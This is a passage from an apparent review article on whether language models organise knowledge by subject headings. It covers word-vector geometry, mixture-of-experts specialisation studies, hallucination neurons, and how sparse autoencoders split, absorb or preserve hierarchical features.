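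The word2vec result is less surprising than the Gemma result because the word2vec vectors and the predictions came from the same matrix, M. The vectors came from its 2,048 strongest positive eigenvectors, and the predictions came from an average over it. Their agreement mainly shows that individual trees follow the average closely enough for the pattern to show despite the variation among them. Gemma is a more independent test, since Google trained it to predict the next token and used far more text.

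The theory also explains the right angles that Park and colleagues found. Nava and Wyart applied the same procedure, including the separate 70 per cent samples, to vectors built from the fitted curve alone. Near-right angles appeared again, but disappeared when the team shuffled the vectors or the parents. So the right angles that survive the split-data control are not evidence of anything beyond co-occurrence.

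The result is limited in two ways. Alignment was "much weaker" in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama 3.2 1B, where the team gave the model a single word such as "Cat" and recorded the hidden state. Models retrieve facts in these layers, so the tree is weakest where it would matter most for recall, although a one-word prompt may give a poor picture of a hidden state. The team also used WordNet to choose the words. Its directions are the main ones among 15 selected words, and a model's whole vocabulary may vary mainly along other directions.

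### Earlier theories of learning from coarse to fine

The idea that networks acquire broad distinctions first is older than language models. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a network that receives an item, such as a canary, and learns to output its properties, such as being able to fly. The network has two layers of weights and no non-linear steps, so they could solve its learning exactly. It decomposes the associations between items and properties into distinctions, such as animals against plants and birds against fish, each with a strength s. The time needed to learn a distinction is about

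t = (τ/s)·ln(s/ε)

where τ sets the pace of learning and ε is the small initial strength. Doubling s roughly halves the time. In hierarchical data, broad distinctions have larger s because they explain more of the properties, so the network separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish. With only one layer of weights, the factor 1/s disappears and the network learns all distinctions at almost the same time.

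Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, replaced the list of properties, which a language model does not receive, with a matrix that records which words ever follow which contexts. They trained a two-layer transformer on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". Within 20 passes through the training data, the model could tell animals from plants, while finer classes, such as things that live in water, emerged between passes 40 and 200. Their mathematical account of this order uses a simpler measure of error than language models normally use, and it leaves out the transformer's architecture.

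Their results on ordinary text give less support to a taxonomy. In samples from children's stories and Wikipedia, Zhao and Thrampoulidis could not interpret the individual directions. Combinations of the five to seven strongest directions yielded recognisable groups, but these were mostly grammatical, such as past-tense verbs, prepositions and proper names. They attribute this to the small samples and simple contexts, and they found richer groups of meanings in GPT-2. The distinction between animals and plants comes first only when the text is about them. In a general vocabulary, the difference between verbs and nouns probably matters more for predicting the next word.

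A model that learns broad categories first may also lose them by the end of training. In *Structure Before Collapse* (2026), small models trained on artificial languages organised their vectors by hidden categories of meaning for part of training, then moved towards a finer arrangement based on individual labels.

### Origin and use

Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their evidence supports only the weaker claim that the geometry doesn't require a mechanism for hierarchy. A language model is trained to predict words, and that partly means predicting which words occur together. A structure can therefore come from word statistics and still affect the model's predictions. In the unembedding, for example, a component shared by animal words affects all their scores, whatever its origin.

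The network of Saxe and colleagues shows how a structure learned from statistics can affect answers. Partway through training it has learned that a salmon is an animal but has not yet separated fish from birds, and its estimate that a salmon can fly rises for a time before it falls. If a researcher then teaches the trained network that a pine has some new property, adjusting only the weights that lead to that property, the network extends the property to a rose with strength

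(h(rose) · h(pine)) / |h(pine)|²

where h is the item's hidden vector. The closer the two vectors, the more the network generalises from pine to rose. No separate mechanism for hierarchy is involved, yet the tree-shaped arrangement controls the inference. Whether large language models generalise in this way is a separate empirical question, which counts of words can't settle.

Conversely, a hierarchy that engineers build in may go unused. Some models that connect images with text use hyperbolic space, in the hope that general concepts will lie near the centre and specific ones farther out. *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (2026) paired 100 image categories with their parent categories and found no such ordering specific to the true pairs. None of the models showed evidence of using a hierarchy of the kinds tested.

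There is also some doubt about what "word statistics" covers. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues developed a related theory for the names of months, whose vectors form a circle. The circle remained after they removed every sentence that mentioned two months. They explain this by a hidden variable, such as the time of year, that governs the co-occurrence statistics as a whole. January and February can then be close together because both appear with words such as "snow". If the tree shape is equally robust, the vectors reflect what owls and hawks have in common, which is closer to a concept than a count of how often "owl" appears near "hawk". Nava and Wyart report no comparable deletion test. They also did not alter a language model's training text and retrain it, so for Gemma they have shown that the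 tree shape matches the statistics, but not that the statistics cause it. No one seems to have published a reply to their paper yet.

### From word pairs to facts and subject headings

The theory concerns single, unambiguous words, but facts also depend on how words are related, which counts of word pairs don't record. "Corn Laws" appears near both 1815, when the laws were passed, and 1846, when they were repealed. The matrix M has a number for each pairing, but neither number records which event happened in that year. A model that gives the right year for each event must have stored more than the geometry of its words. The theory is compatible with the model storing this extra information in a way that either follows the tree or ignores it.

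For subject headings, the theory predicts that the vectors of words economists often use together should share a component, which we could call economics. It doesn't require this component to be above or below a component for history in a tree. Saxe and colleagues call this cross-cutting structure. Their example is the distinction between male and female, which applies to animals in many branches of the biological tree. A network learns a direction for it that runs across those branches. Economics and British history should cross in the same way, and the vector for the Corn Laws should have a large component in both directions.

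Co-occurrence can even make a topic that belongs to two fields look like a parent category. Suppose, for illustration, that "Corn Laws" appears 1.80 times as often as chance near both "inflation" and "Reform Act", while these two appear near each other 1.18 times as often as chance. If each name is treated as a single word, the matrix for the three names is identical to the one for plant, flower and tree. The strongest contrast between "inflation" and "Reform Act" has an eigenvalue of 1.80 and puts "Corn Laws" at zero, just as the flower–tree split does with "plant", even though inflation is not a kind of Corn Law. M is symmetric and does not distinguish is-a links from other associations, so a researcher who recovers a tree from these vectors needs another source to know that its links are is-a links.

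The facts under a heading, as opposed to its vocabulary, may not form a group at all. Saxe and colleagues derived a condition for when their network learns a category hidden among unrelated items. Its coherence must exceed 1, where

coherence = signal × (members × shared properties) / √(all items × all properties)

The signal is (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)), where p is the probability that a member has one of the category's properties and q is the background probability. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a signal of 1, a category whose 40 members share 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26, so the network learns it. If they share only 10 properties, the coherence drops to 0.32 and the network doesn't learn it. Birds share many properties, but the facts under economics share very few. The formula is exact only for separate categories in a linear network, but it suggests that a model could have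 a clear direction for economics vocabulary without storing economics facts as a group.

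## The view that subject headings are only labels

People who hold the third view expect that a model's division of work will usually not correspond to fields such as economics, even if the model has a direction for a field's vocabulary. Librarians, universities and exam boards drew up subject headings to shelve books, run departments and set exams, whereas training a language model favours any division of work that improves the next prediction. The work could be divided by language, writing style, kind of punctuation or step of a calculation. Facts about the Corn Laws and about inflation would then share a heading only because people file them together.

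### Three classifications of the same subjects

The people who maintain subject headings don't agree on them. Many American research libraries shelve their books by the Library of Congress Classification. OpenAlex, an open index of research publications, sorts works into about 4,500 topics, grouped into 252 subfields, 26 fields and four domains. Wikidata's volunteer editors decide how to classify its entries.

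| Subject | Library of Congress Classification | OpenAlex | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botany and zoology | Two divisions of science, beside biology | Parts of "Agricultural and Biological Sciences" | Branches of biology |
| Cell biology | Part of the division for natural history and biology | Part of "Biochemistry, Genetics and Molecular Biology" | Branch of biology |
| Economics | Several divisions of the social sciences, along with commerce and finance | One field, with econometrics and finance | A social science |
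| History | Main classes of its own, on a level with science | A subfield of "Arts and Humanities", in the social sciences domain | A discipline that editors can put under several parents |

Only one of the three systems has the textbook tree, in which biology divides into botany and zoology. OpenAlex has no field called biology. A book has one place on a shelf and an OpenAlex topic has one subfield, but a Wikidata item can have several parents. A librarian has to shelve a book on the Corn Laws under either tariff policy or British history, while a Wikidata editor can file it under both.

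A model can't match all three systems where they conflict. If it grouped botany and zoology in one larger unit, it would agree with Wikidata and disagree with the Library of Congress. It could still match what all three share, such as placing cell biology close to genetics and far from monetary policy. Because the systems differ, a claim about "the" human taxonomy is incomplete until the researcher says which one.

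### The dispute over experts

Mixture-of-experts models are a natural place to look for a model's own division of labour, because their designers provide the experts but don't specify what each should handle. Instead, the router in each layer learns during training which experts should process which tokens.

Early studies of mixture-of-experts models disagreed about whether experts specialise by topic. Mixtral's developers saw no "obvious patterns" linking topics to the model's eight experts per layer, according to *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026). OLMoE's developers reported that, in a model with 64 experts per layer, some experts favoured particular domains. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes one camp that believes experts specialise in broad fields such as biology or coding, and another that believes routing follows the surface form of the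 text, such as the identity of the token.

Both camps mostly took text from labelled sources, such as code repositories and academic papers, and counted how often the router chose each expert. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, object that this can only test whether the experts match categories the researcher chose beforehand, and that those categories are coarse. The label also covers a whole document, while the router chooses experts for each token, so a maths problem about a train journey is counted as maths even though many of its tokens have nothing to do with maths. Counting also gives every chosen expert equal weight, although one of them may contribute very little to the layer's output.

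### Splitting a feature among experts

Zhuo and colleagues therefore started from features instead of subjects. They studied Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 48 layers and 128 experts in each, of which the router picks eight per token. For layers 4, 30 and 46, they trained a sparse autoencoder with about a million features on the output of the experts. That output is a weighted sum,

y = g₁u₁ + g₂u₂ + … + g₈u₈

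where u₁ is the vector produced by the first chosen expert and g₁ is the weight the router gives it. The autoencoder computes the activation of an active feature i by taking a dot product with y and adding a constant:

activation of i = wᵢ · y + bᵢ = g₁(wᵢ · u₁) + … + g₈(wᵢ · u₈) + bᵢ

So the activation is exactly the sum of one contribution per expert, plus the constant. Suppose the router gives expert A a weight of 0.2 and expert B a weight of 0.3, and their vectors have dot products of 10 and 1 with a feature for Java import statements. Expert A then contributes 2.0 and expert B 0.3. If no other expert adds anything, A accounts for 87 per cent of the experts' contribution, even though the router gave B more weight and counting selections would credit the two equally.

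The team set negative contributions to zero, averaged each expert's share of each feature over 1.5 billion tokens, and rescaled the averages so that each feature's shares add up to 1. They define an expert as dominating a feature if its share is at least 0.2. An even split among 128 experts would give each a share of about 0.008.

| | Layer 4 | Layer 30 | Layer 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features with exactly one dominating expert | 57.4% | 62.1% | 56.7% |
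| Features with one or two | 89.9% | 85.1% | 92.7% |
| Features with none | 7.0% | 13.6% | 3.7% |

"Dominates" is a strong word for a share of 0.2, since an expert could qualify while the others together supplied four-fifths of the feature's activation. But activation is concentrated on individual tokens. At layer 30, the largest contribution to an active feature averages 51 per cent of the total, while the largest router weight averages only 23 per cent, so the router's preferences alone don't account for the concentration.

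Different experts also dominate different features. In each of the three layers, between 37 and 41 per cent of the 8,128 pairs of experts had no dominated feature in common. A tenth of the pairs accounted for most of the overlap.

### What the experts at layer 30 work on

To find out what each expert does, Zhuo and colleagues sampled up to 2,000 of the features it dominates and had GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, briefly describe each one from passages that activated it and the tokens it made more or less likely. Of the features sampled from Expert 50, 86.7 per cent concerned Java development, compared with 1.9 per cent of those sampled from the other experts. For Expert 57, 78.6 per cent concerned front-end web code, compared with 3.5 per cent for the other experts. Mathematics is also divided, with one expert for geometry and another for arithmetic and polynomials.

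GPT-5.5 then gave each expert a label of at most nine words and sorted the 128 labels into eleven domains that it devised itself. Computing was the largest, with 28 experts. Text form, which covers punctuation, document layout, delimiters and garbled characters, was second, with 21, and mathematics and reasoning had 20. Text form, "language" and "entities and identifiers" together contain 36 experts, or 28 per cent of the layer. Libraries don't shelve books under sentence endings or strings of digits, so a subject taxonomy would have to scatter these experts across its headings.

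Biology, economics and history do not appear among the eleven domains. Some of the labels that mention them show where they went.

| Subject | Label of the expert | Domain |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Biological and biomedical terminology | Applied science |
| Biology | Mechanical engineering specifications and botanical morphology | Applied science |
| Biology | Animals and classical arts | Culture and recreation |
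| Economics | Political economy and social policy discourse | Society and law |
| Economics | Financial market news and weather forecasts | Commerce |
| History | History, languages and cultural geography | Culture and recreation |
| History | Legal documents, citations, and American history | Society and law |

Botany shares an expert with mechanical engineering, and animals share one with the classical arts. A curriculum would probably not group either pair together. A passage on the repeal of the Corn Laws might draw on the experts for political economy, history and legal documents, as well as one labelled "date, time, and duration expressions".

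The list of domains is weaker evidence than the split of activations. GPT-5.5 was told to form about ten groups, which left little room for separate biology or history groups. It was also told that an expert might specialise in something other than a subject area, which guards against forcing every expert into a subject but may have encouraged non-subject labels. The autoencoder at layer 30 left a quarter of the variation in the experts' output unexplained. All of this evidence comes from one model, and Zhuo and colleagues chose the text they studied it with themselves because Qwen's developers have not disclosed their training data.

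The same data also contain evidence of grouping by subject. Of the 20 pairs of experts whose dominated features overlap most at layer 30, 19 fall within a single domain, compared with 12.8 per cent of all possible pairs. The remaining pair joins LaTeX algebra to chemical notation, which look alike on the page. Shared features make two experts' labels more alike because they help to determine both, but they make up a median of only 12.3 per cent of these experts' features, so most of the material behind the labels is separate. However, experts in the same domain do not always share a subject. Of the three same-domain pairs that Zhuo and colleagues describe, one concerns web programming, but the others concern punctuation and garbled characters.

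Java is also a subject, which a library would file under programming languages, within computing. An expert for Java contradicts the idea that experts correspond to broad fields, but it is consistent with the model's divisions resembling the lower levels of a human taxonomy. Zhuo and colleagues conjecture that a model draws finer distinctions where it has more training text, which would explain why computing and mathematics have so many experts and art appears in only one label. Librarians similarly subdivide the classes in which they hold the most books. The experts for text form and the mixed pairings are therefore better evidence for the third view than the fineness of the divisions.

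### Task specialists or bundles of topics

Herbst and colleagues think that experts specialize in narrow tasks, and that both camps in the older dispute were wrong. To describe an expert, they collected the 20 passages in which it added the largest vector to the hidden state, and had a language model write one sentence describing what the expert does. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics. Another completes chemical word endings such as "-amine". They also found experts that roughly match a subject field, including one for patents and legal documents, but they argue that "closing brackets in LaTeX" describes an expert's work better than "mathematics" would.

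Their numerical test grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of similar words. For each grouping, they measured how far the words promoted by an expert differed from the average for its layer. In late layers of OLMoE, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they take as evidence that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad fields. Part of that result would appear however the experts specialized, because merging clusters can hide a difference between an expert and its layer but can't create one, so finer groupings tend to give higher scores. This doesn't by itself explain why the gap appears in the late layers.

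They also wrote new sentences to fit the descriptions of 30 experts and checked whether the right expert helped produce the expected word. In most cases it was among the top eight contributors. OLMoE uses only eight experts per token, so this shows little more than that the router selected the expert. But a random expert would be selected only one time in eight, so the descriptions do predict something about when an expert is in use.

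Lasy and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the same model. They point out that text contains far more narrow topics than a layer has experts, so each expert must take several. They propose that these topics are mostly unrelated, whereas an expert that corresponded to a field would take related ones, such as anatomy, diseases and surgery. One expert in their study responds both to preprocessor directives in C and to herbs and spices.

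They give two reasons why training might produce such bundles. First, topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Second, developers usually add a penalty during training that pushes the router to use all experts about equally. If a batch of training text covers only a few fields, the router has to spread each field over many experts to avoid the penalty. This second reason depends on small batches, but OLMoE's contained four million tokens, enough for many documents on different subjects.

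To test the idea, for each expert they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They also sorted descriptions of features into about 50 clusters by meaning. They argue that an expert devoted to one field should have all 20 features in one cluster, while 20 random features would fall into about 16.6 clusters. The average was 11.3 at layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and 10.8 at layer 15 of OLMoE. An expert's features are thus more closely related than random ones, but far from all being in one cluster. Expecting a single cluster is rather strict, though, because with 50 clusters, an expert for all of medicine could easily have features in several.

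Lasy and colleagues disagree with Herbst and colleagues largely because the two teams looked at different passages. Herbst and colleagues used the strongest 20 passages, which show an expert's most conspicuous activity, often a single task. Lasy and colleagues sampled the expert's features more widely and found its other activities too. They also tested both kinds of description on passages where the expert was in use only 15 per cent of the time. The scores, which had a maximum of 1, combined how many uses a description caught with how many of its predictions were right. For OLMoE, their own descriptions averaged 0.60, and those produced with Herbst and colleagues' method averaged 0.31. For 19 per cent of the experts, the descriptions from Herbst and colleagues' method were so narrow that they scored zero. Herbst and colleagues had reported scores above 0.8 for most experts, but their test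 was easier because it had equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so answering "in use" every time would score 0.67.

Expert 50 in Qwen3 fits neither account of a typical expert. Java accounts for 86.7 per cent of its sampled features, so it is hardly a bundle of topics, but it isn't confined to one operation either. Expert 72 in the same layer is a bundle, labelled "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness". Experts therefore vary. The number of experts per layer may also matter. Qwen3 has 128, while gpt-oss-20b has 32 and so must fit more topics into each.

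### Subjects inside mixed experts

Even if experts are mixtures, a subject might still have its own neurons inside them. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for such neurons in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. They ran six models on text from five areas: chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, including the router's weight, and selected the top 6.25 per cent in each layer. Two samples from the same area shared between 58 and 74 per cent of their selected neurons, depending on the model. Samples from different areas shared 15 to 24 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for neurons picked at random.

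Neurons selected for only one area were concentrated in a minority of experts. The 13 to 23 per cent of experts with more than an even share held 66 to 83 per cent of these neurons. The router also sent these experts more tokens from that area than from others. Zhou and colleagues conclude that an expert can serve several areas but serve one more than the others, and that this is why some researchers find domain experts while others find no clear boundaries.

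This is the best evidence in the section for subject-like organisation, and the selected neurons matter, since removing an area's top neurons affected the model's performance. But only three of the five areas (medicine, mathematics and code) are subjects in the library sense. The others are a language (Chinese) and a style (chat). Task format also made a large difference. When Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with free-form tasks on the same content, the overlap averaged 35 per cent, little more than half of what they found between two samples in the same format. Elhelo and colleagues found that a model can retrieve a fact in one question format but not in another, which also suggests that format matters.

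Developers can also train experts to specialise by subject more than they do under ordinary training. *EMO* (2026) compares a standard mixture-of-experts model, whose experts specialise by wording, with one trained by a different method, whose experts specialise by topic. On documents that people had sorted into 24 domains, the second model used similar experts for related domains and clearly different ones for unrelated domains. The standard model showed the same pattern more weakly, mainly in its later layers.

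Human categories match the divisions inside models more closely for objects than for subjects. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, a 2026 study of models that process both images and text, compared the experts used for 200 kinds of object. The closer two kinds were in WordNet, the more experts they shared, even when the objects did not look alike. But WordNet's links are is-a links (a spaniel is a dog), so the result doesn't carry over to subject headings.

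### Subject neurons in dense models

Models without experts have no ready-made units to inspect, so researchers have examined individual neurons instead. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, claimed that Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, has distinct regions for different academic subjects. They used multiple-choice questions in biology, physics, chemistry, mathematics, computer science and geography. For each question, they estimated how much every neuron contributed to the right answer by raising its activation in steps from zero to its actual value. They gave less weight to neurons that turned up for many questions and discarded the most common ones. When they mapped the remaining neurons by layer and position within the layer, bright patches appeared in the middle layers.

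The comparison with regions of the brain is misleading because a neuron's position within a transformer layer has no meaning. If we shuffle the neurons in a feed-forward layer and move their weights with them, the model computes the same thing, but the patches on the map break up. Only the depth of a patch and the identity of its neurons are informative. The method is also biased towards finding separate sets of neurons, because it penalises neurons that many questions share.

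Even so, Chen and colleagues found that subjects shared more neurons with each other than languages did. They also doubled or zeroed the activations of the neurons they had found for a question, and compared the effect on that question with the effect on unrelated ones. For subjects, boosting the neurons affected the original question 4.4 times as much as unrelated ones, and suppressing them affected it 5.6 times as much. For questions in different languages, the ratios were 41.2 and 36.0. Languages such as Japanese therefore come closer to having their own neurons in Llama-2-7B than subjects such as chemistry do. Chen and colleagues didn't test economics or history.

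Earlier research had found that under 0.1 per cent of a model's neurons could predict whether it was about to hallucinate, that is, give a false answer with apparent confidence. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested whether the same neurons predict hallucinations in every field. They trained classifiers on neuron activations in six areas: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. They then measured how often a classifier rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be a hallucination than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is chance. Across five models, the average was 0.783 when training and test questions came from the same area and 0.563 when they came from different areas.

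Vaddi and Vaddi offer three explanations. The model may store the knowledge of each field in different neurons, so that retrieval failures show up in different places. It may instead use different reasoning processes for law, code and moral questions. Or its confidence may be off in a different way in each field. Only the first explanation would mean that the model stores knowledge by field. They think their data favour the first two but cannot settle the matter. When they switched off the neurons that predict errors, the rate of wrong answers changed by only 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, so those neurons apparently do little to cause the errors.

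Their design doesn't exclude a fourth explanation, which is that the six areas are also six kinds of task. The finance questions ask for the sentiment of a sentence, the code questions ask whether a program has a security flaw, and the general-knowledge questions ask for a name or a fact. Classifiers transferred best between law and science, at about 0.7 in both directions. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both fields rely on structured reasoning. But both tests are multiple-choice, and Zhou and colleagues' results show how much question format can matter.

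Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, compared three sets of open-ended questions: general trivia, biomedicine, and questions people had typed into a search engine. Classifiers trained on one set worked better than chance on each of the others. In Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, the trivia and biomedicine sets had four neurons in common, while the trivia and search-engine sets, which both cover general knowledge, had one. Based on subject headings, we would expect the opposite, but the evidence is thin because each set had ten neurons or fewer.

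Their more important result is that 19 of the 22 neurons they selected across the three sets had a close substitute, an unselected neuron whose activation rose and fell almost in step with that of the selected one. The type of classifier both teams used keeps one neuron from such a group more or less arbitrarily and drops the rest, so two fields could yield different lists of neurons even if the model handled them similarly. A difference between lists is therefore weak evidence on its own. The poor transfer that Vaddi and Vaddi measured is harder to dismiss, since close substitutes should transfer together.

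### Responding to a subject and storing its facts

Most of these measurements record when a component is active or what it adds to the output, which doesn't establish which facts it stores. The expert for "political economy and social policy discourse" may respond to a passage on the Corn Laws because of its recognisable vocabulary, and may only make words like "reform" and "interests" more likely. The year of the laws' repeal, 1846, could come from elsewhere in the model. The expert for date expressions may store no facts about history and still be needed whenever the model writes a year. Each expert also belongs to a single layer, while recalling a typical fact involves several.

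Interventions test storage more directly, but the existing ones make the wrong comparison. Chen and colleagues changed the neurons for one question, then measured the effect on that question and on questions from unrelated fields. If biology facts are stored together, changing the neurons for one biology question should also make the model worse at others, but the ratio they report leaves those out. When Zhou and colleagues removed the neurons for medicine, the model could have lost medical facts, medical vocabulary or the ability to handle that kind of test. Sakata and colleagues tried to push a model from one research topic to another and mostly failed, but they worked with topics, not facts.

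Zhuo and colleagues suggest removing one expert and checking whether the damage falls mainly on the features it dominates. To adapt this experiment to the question, a researcher could remove the political economy expert and compare the model's recall of economics facts with its recall of equally obscure facts in law or geography. If the expert only supplies vocabulary, the model should still answer correctly but write less like an economist.

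## Do the features found inside models form a tree?

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on a model's hidden states and only afterwards look at what each feature responds to. They don't need experts that engineers built into the model or categories that lexicographers drew up beforehand, as in WordNet, so a tree among the features would not simply repeat categories the researchers had put in. But the training also affects which features the autoencoder finds, so it can hide a tree that exists in the model or produce a false one.

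The autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ of a hidden state x adds up the features' vectors, each multiplied by the feature's activation (f₁, f₂ and so on, never negative). Training minimises the cost

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, which discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once. Some designs replace the penalty with a fixed number of active features. Either way, the researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary.

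### Splitting and absorption

When researchers enlarge the dictionary, a general feature often splits into several specific ones, which is called feature splitting. A feature for mathematics, for example, may be replaced by features for algebra and geometry. This resembles a tree gaining a new level, but the parent is in the smaller dictionary and the children are in the larger one, which may no longer have a feature for mathematics as a whole. Features can also split in ways that aren't taxonomic. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports one feature for words that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for those that begin with a capital "L".

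In feature absorption, the general feature remains but stops firing wherever a specific feature already represents the general concept. Suppose a model represents "animal" with a unit vector a, and adds a perpendicular unit vector d when the animal is a dog. Of 100 texts about animals, 20 are about dogs. An autoencoder with two features can represent these texts in two ways.

| | Separate features | Absorption |
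|---|---|---|
| "Animal" feature fires on | All 100 texts | The 80 texts without dogs |
| Vector of the "dog" feature | d | a + d |
| Active features in a text about a dog | 2 | 1 |
| Active features summed over all texts | 120 | 100 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Absorption gives the same reconstruction with fewer active features. It also lowers the penalty above, which adds up activations instead of counting features. Autoencoders usually keep feature vectors at length 1. Since a + d has length √2, the absorbed "dog" feature needs an activation of about 1.41, whereas the two separate features need 1 each. The penalty for a text about a dog therefore falls from 2λ to about 1.41λ.

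Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature (the child) occurred only with another (the parent), as "dog" does with "animal", the autoencoder's parent feature stopped firing whenever the child was present, and its vector for the child came to include the parent's.

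They found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 2B. One feature fired on most words that begin with "s" but not on "short", which had a feature of its own. The model could still name the first letter of "short". Its preference for the right letter dropped sharply when they switched off the "short" feature. Switching it off had no significant effect if they had already removed the "starts with S" direction from the feature's vector, so the "short" feature had been carrying the information about the first letter.

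Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that others had published. So if an "animal" feature doesn't activate on a text about a dog, the model may still represent the dog as an animal, with the "animal" component contained in the "dog" feature.

### How the settings shape the tree

An autoencoder can distort a hierarchy in ways other than absorption. A dictionary that is too small mixes the levels. In one test, *Feature Hedging* (2025) gave an autoencoder a single feature for data with a parent and a child, where the child was present in a fifth of the parent's cases. The feature became a mixture of the two, and a heavier sparsity penalty did not separate them. The penalty can also create categories, because using one feature for "red triangle" incurs a smaller penalty than using "red" and "triangle" together. *Tree SAE* (2026)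 calls this problem feature composition.

Children can disappear too. *HiPACE* (2026) applies the word "absorption" to this opposite case, in which one feature for fruit replaces separate ones for apple, banana and pear. Its formula puts the change at

λ = α²k/(k − 1)

where k is the number of children active at once and α measures how far each differs from what they share. We can get the same formula by counting. If one parent replaces k children, the autoencoder saves k − 1 active features but leaves an error of α² for each child, or kα² in all. With α = 0.5 and two children, the parent alone becomes cheaper once λ exceeds 0.5. With many children, the threshold is close to 0.25. The researcher who sets λ can therefore determine which level of the tree appears.

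In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that many of these distortions disappear in larger dictionaries. In their theory, a model builds its vectors from a fixed set of features, and larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. A parent that splits in a medium-sized dictionary should return in a large one. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 per cent of the feature vectors in the 4,096-feature dictionary had a close match in every larger dictionary.

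They also looked for known categories in three hierarchies: opening letters of words, places and biological species. For each category, they picked the best-matching feature and tested it on new examples. At every level of all three hierarchies, the best average match came from one of the two largest dictionaries. The feature for words beginning with "a" behaved as the theory predicts, matching less well as the dictionary grew and then better again. But the larger dictionaries allowed up to 128 active features per text, compared with 32 in the smallest. When the team gave the smaller dictionaries the same limit, the dip disappeared. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active features.

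This is more optimistic than the conclusion of Chanin and colleagues, who doubted that changing the size or sparsity would be enough. The two teams studied different kinds of vector, so the results don't directly conflict. Peng and colleagues' theory also limits what features can tell us about geometry. If "dog" never occurs without "animal", then for any c of zero or more,

f(animal)·a + f(dog)·d = (f(animal) + c·f(dog))·a + f(dog)·(d − c·a)

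Both sides give the same vector, and their features fire on the same texts. We can therefore tell from the data when each feature fires, but not whether the "dog" vector should include some of the "animal" vector. This makes the features a poor test of Park and colleagues' claim that it does.

### Autoencoders that keep the parent

Other researchers have changed the autoencoder to preserve general features. Matryoshka autoencoders contain dictionaries of increasing size, each nested inside the next. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained each dictionary to reconstruct the hidden state using only its own features. Suppose the smallest dictionary has an "animal" feature but no "dog" feature. If "animal" fires on a text about a dog, the dictionary misses only d, an error of 1. If it doesn't fire, the dictionary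 misses a + d, an error of 2. Training therefore favors keeping "animal" active on texts about dogs, even though a larger dictionary has a "dog" feature.

On artificial data with a known tree, the Matryoshka version kept parent features active when their children fired, and an ordinary autoencoder did not. On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active features per token, the Matryoshka version had significantly lower absorption and slightly worse reconstruction. The nesting puts general features before specific ones, but it does not link a child to a particular parent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that it also does not ensure that the same features appear in another training run.

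*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds those links into the design. Its hierarchical autoencoder gives every general feature a small dictionary of more specific features, which can be active only when the general feature is. Following Park and colleagues, it represents a corgi as "dog" plus whatever distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. On Gemma 2 2B, the hierarchical autoencoder reconstructed hidden states better than an ordinary autoencoder with the same number of top-level features, and it showed less absorption.

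It also used more similar features across languages. The team translated 1,000 English passages, took the eight strongest features at the end of each version, and counted those that appeared in only one of the two versions being compared. The average count, which could be at most 16, fell from 9.8 to 8.4 for English and French and from 7.2 to 5.7 for French and Spanish.

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, changed how the autoencoder chooses features. An ordinary autoencoder chooses all the features for a hidden state in one step, while theirs uses matching pursuit. This method selects the feature that best fits the hidden state, subtracts its contribution and repeats the search on the remainder. After subtracting "animal", it might select a feature for the difference between a dog and other animals. The remainder is always at right angles to the feature just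 subtracted, which suits the geometry that Park and colleagues described.

The team reports that, on artificial trees, only this method preserved the structure both within and between levels. Their other tests used models that process images, or images and text. But matching pursuit doesn't rule out absorption. If the dictionary contains a feature for a + d, that feature fits a text about a dog perfectly, and the search ends after one step.

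### When the tool supplies the tree

When a tool is designed to output a tree, getting a tree from it is weak evidence that the model contains one. Muchane and colleagues' autoencoder gives every general feature a fixed number of children, whatever data they train it on. Better reconstruction doesn't prove that the model contains a tree either, because each added dictionary also gives the autoencoder more capacity.

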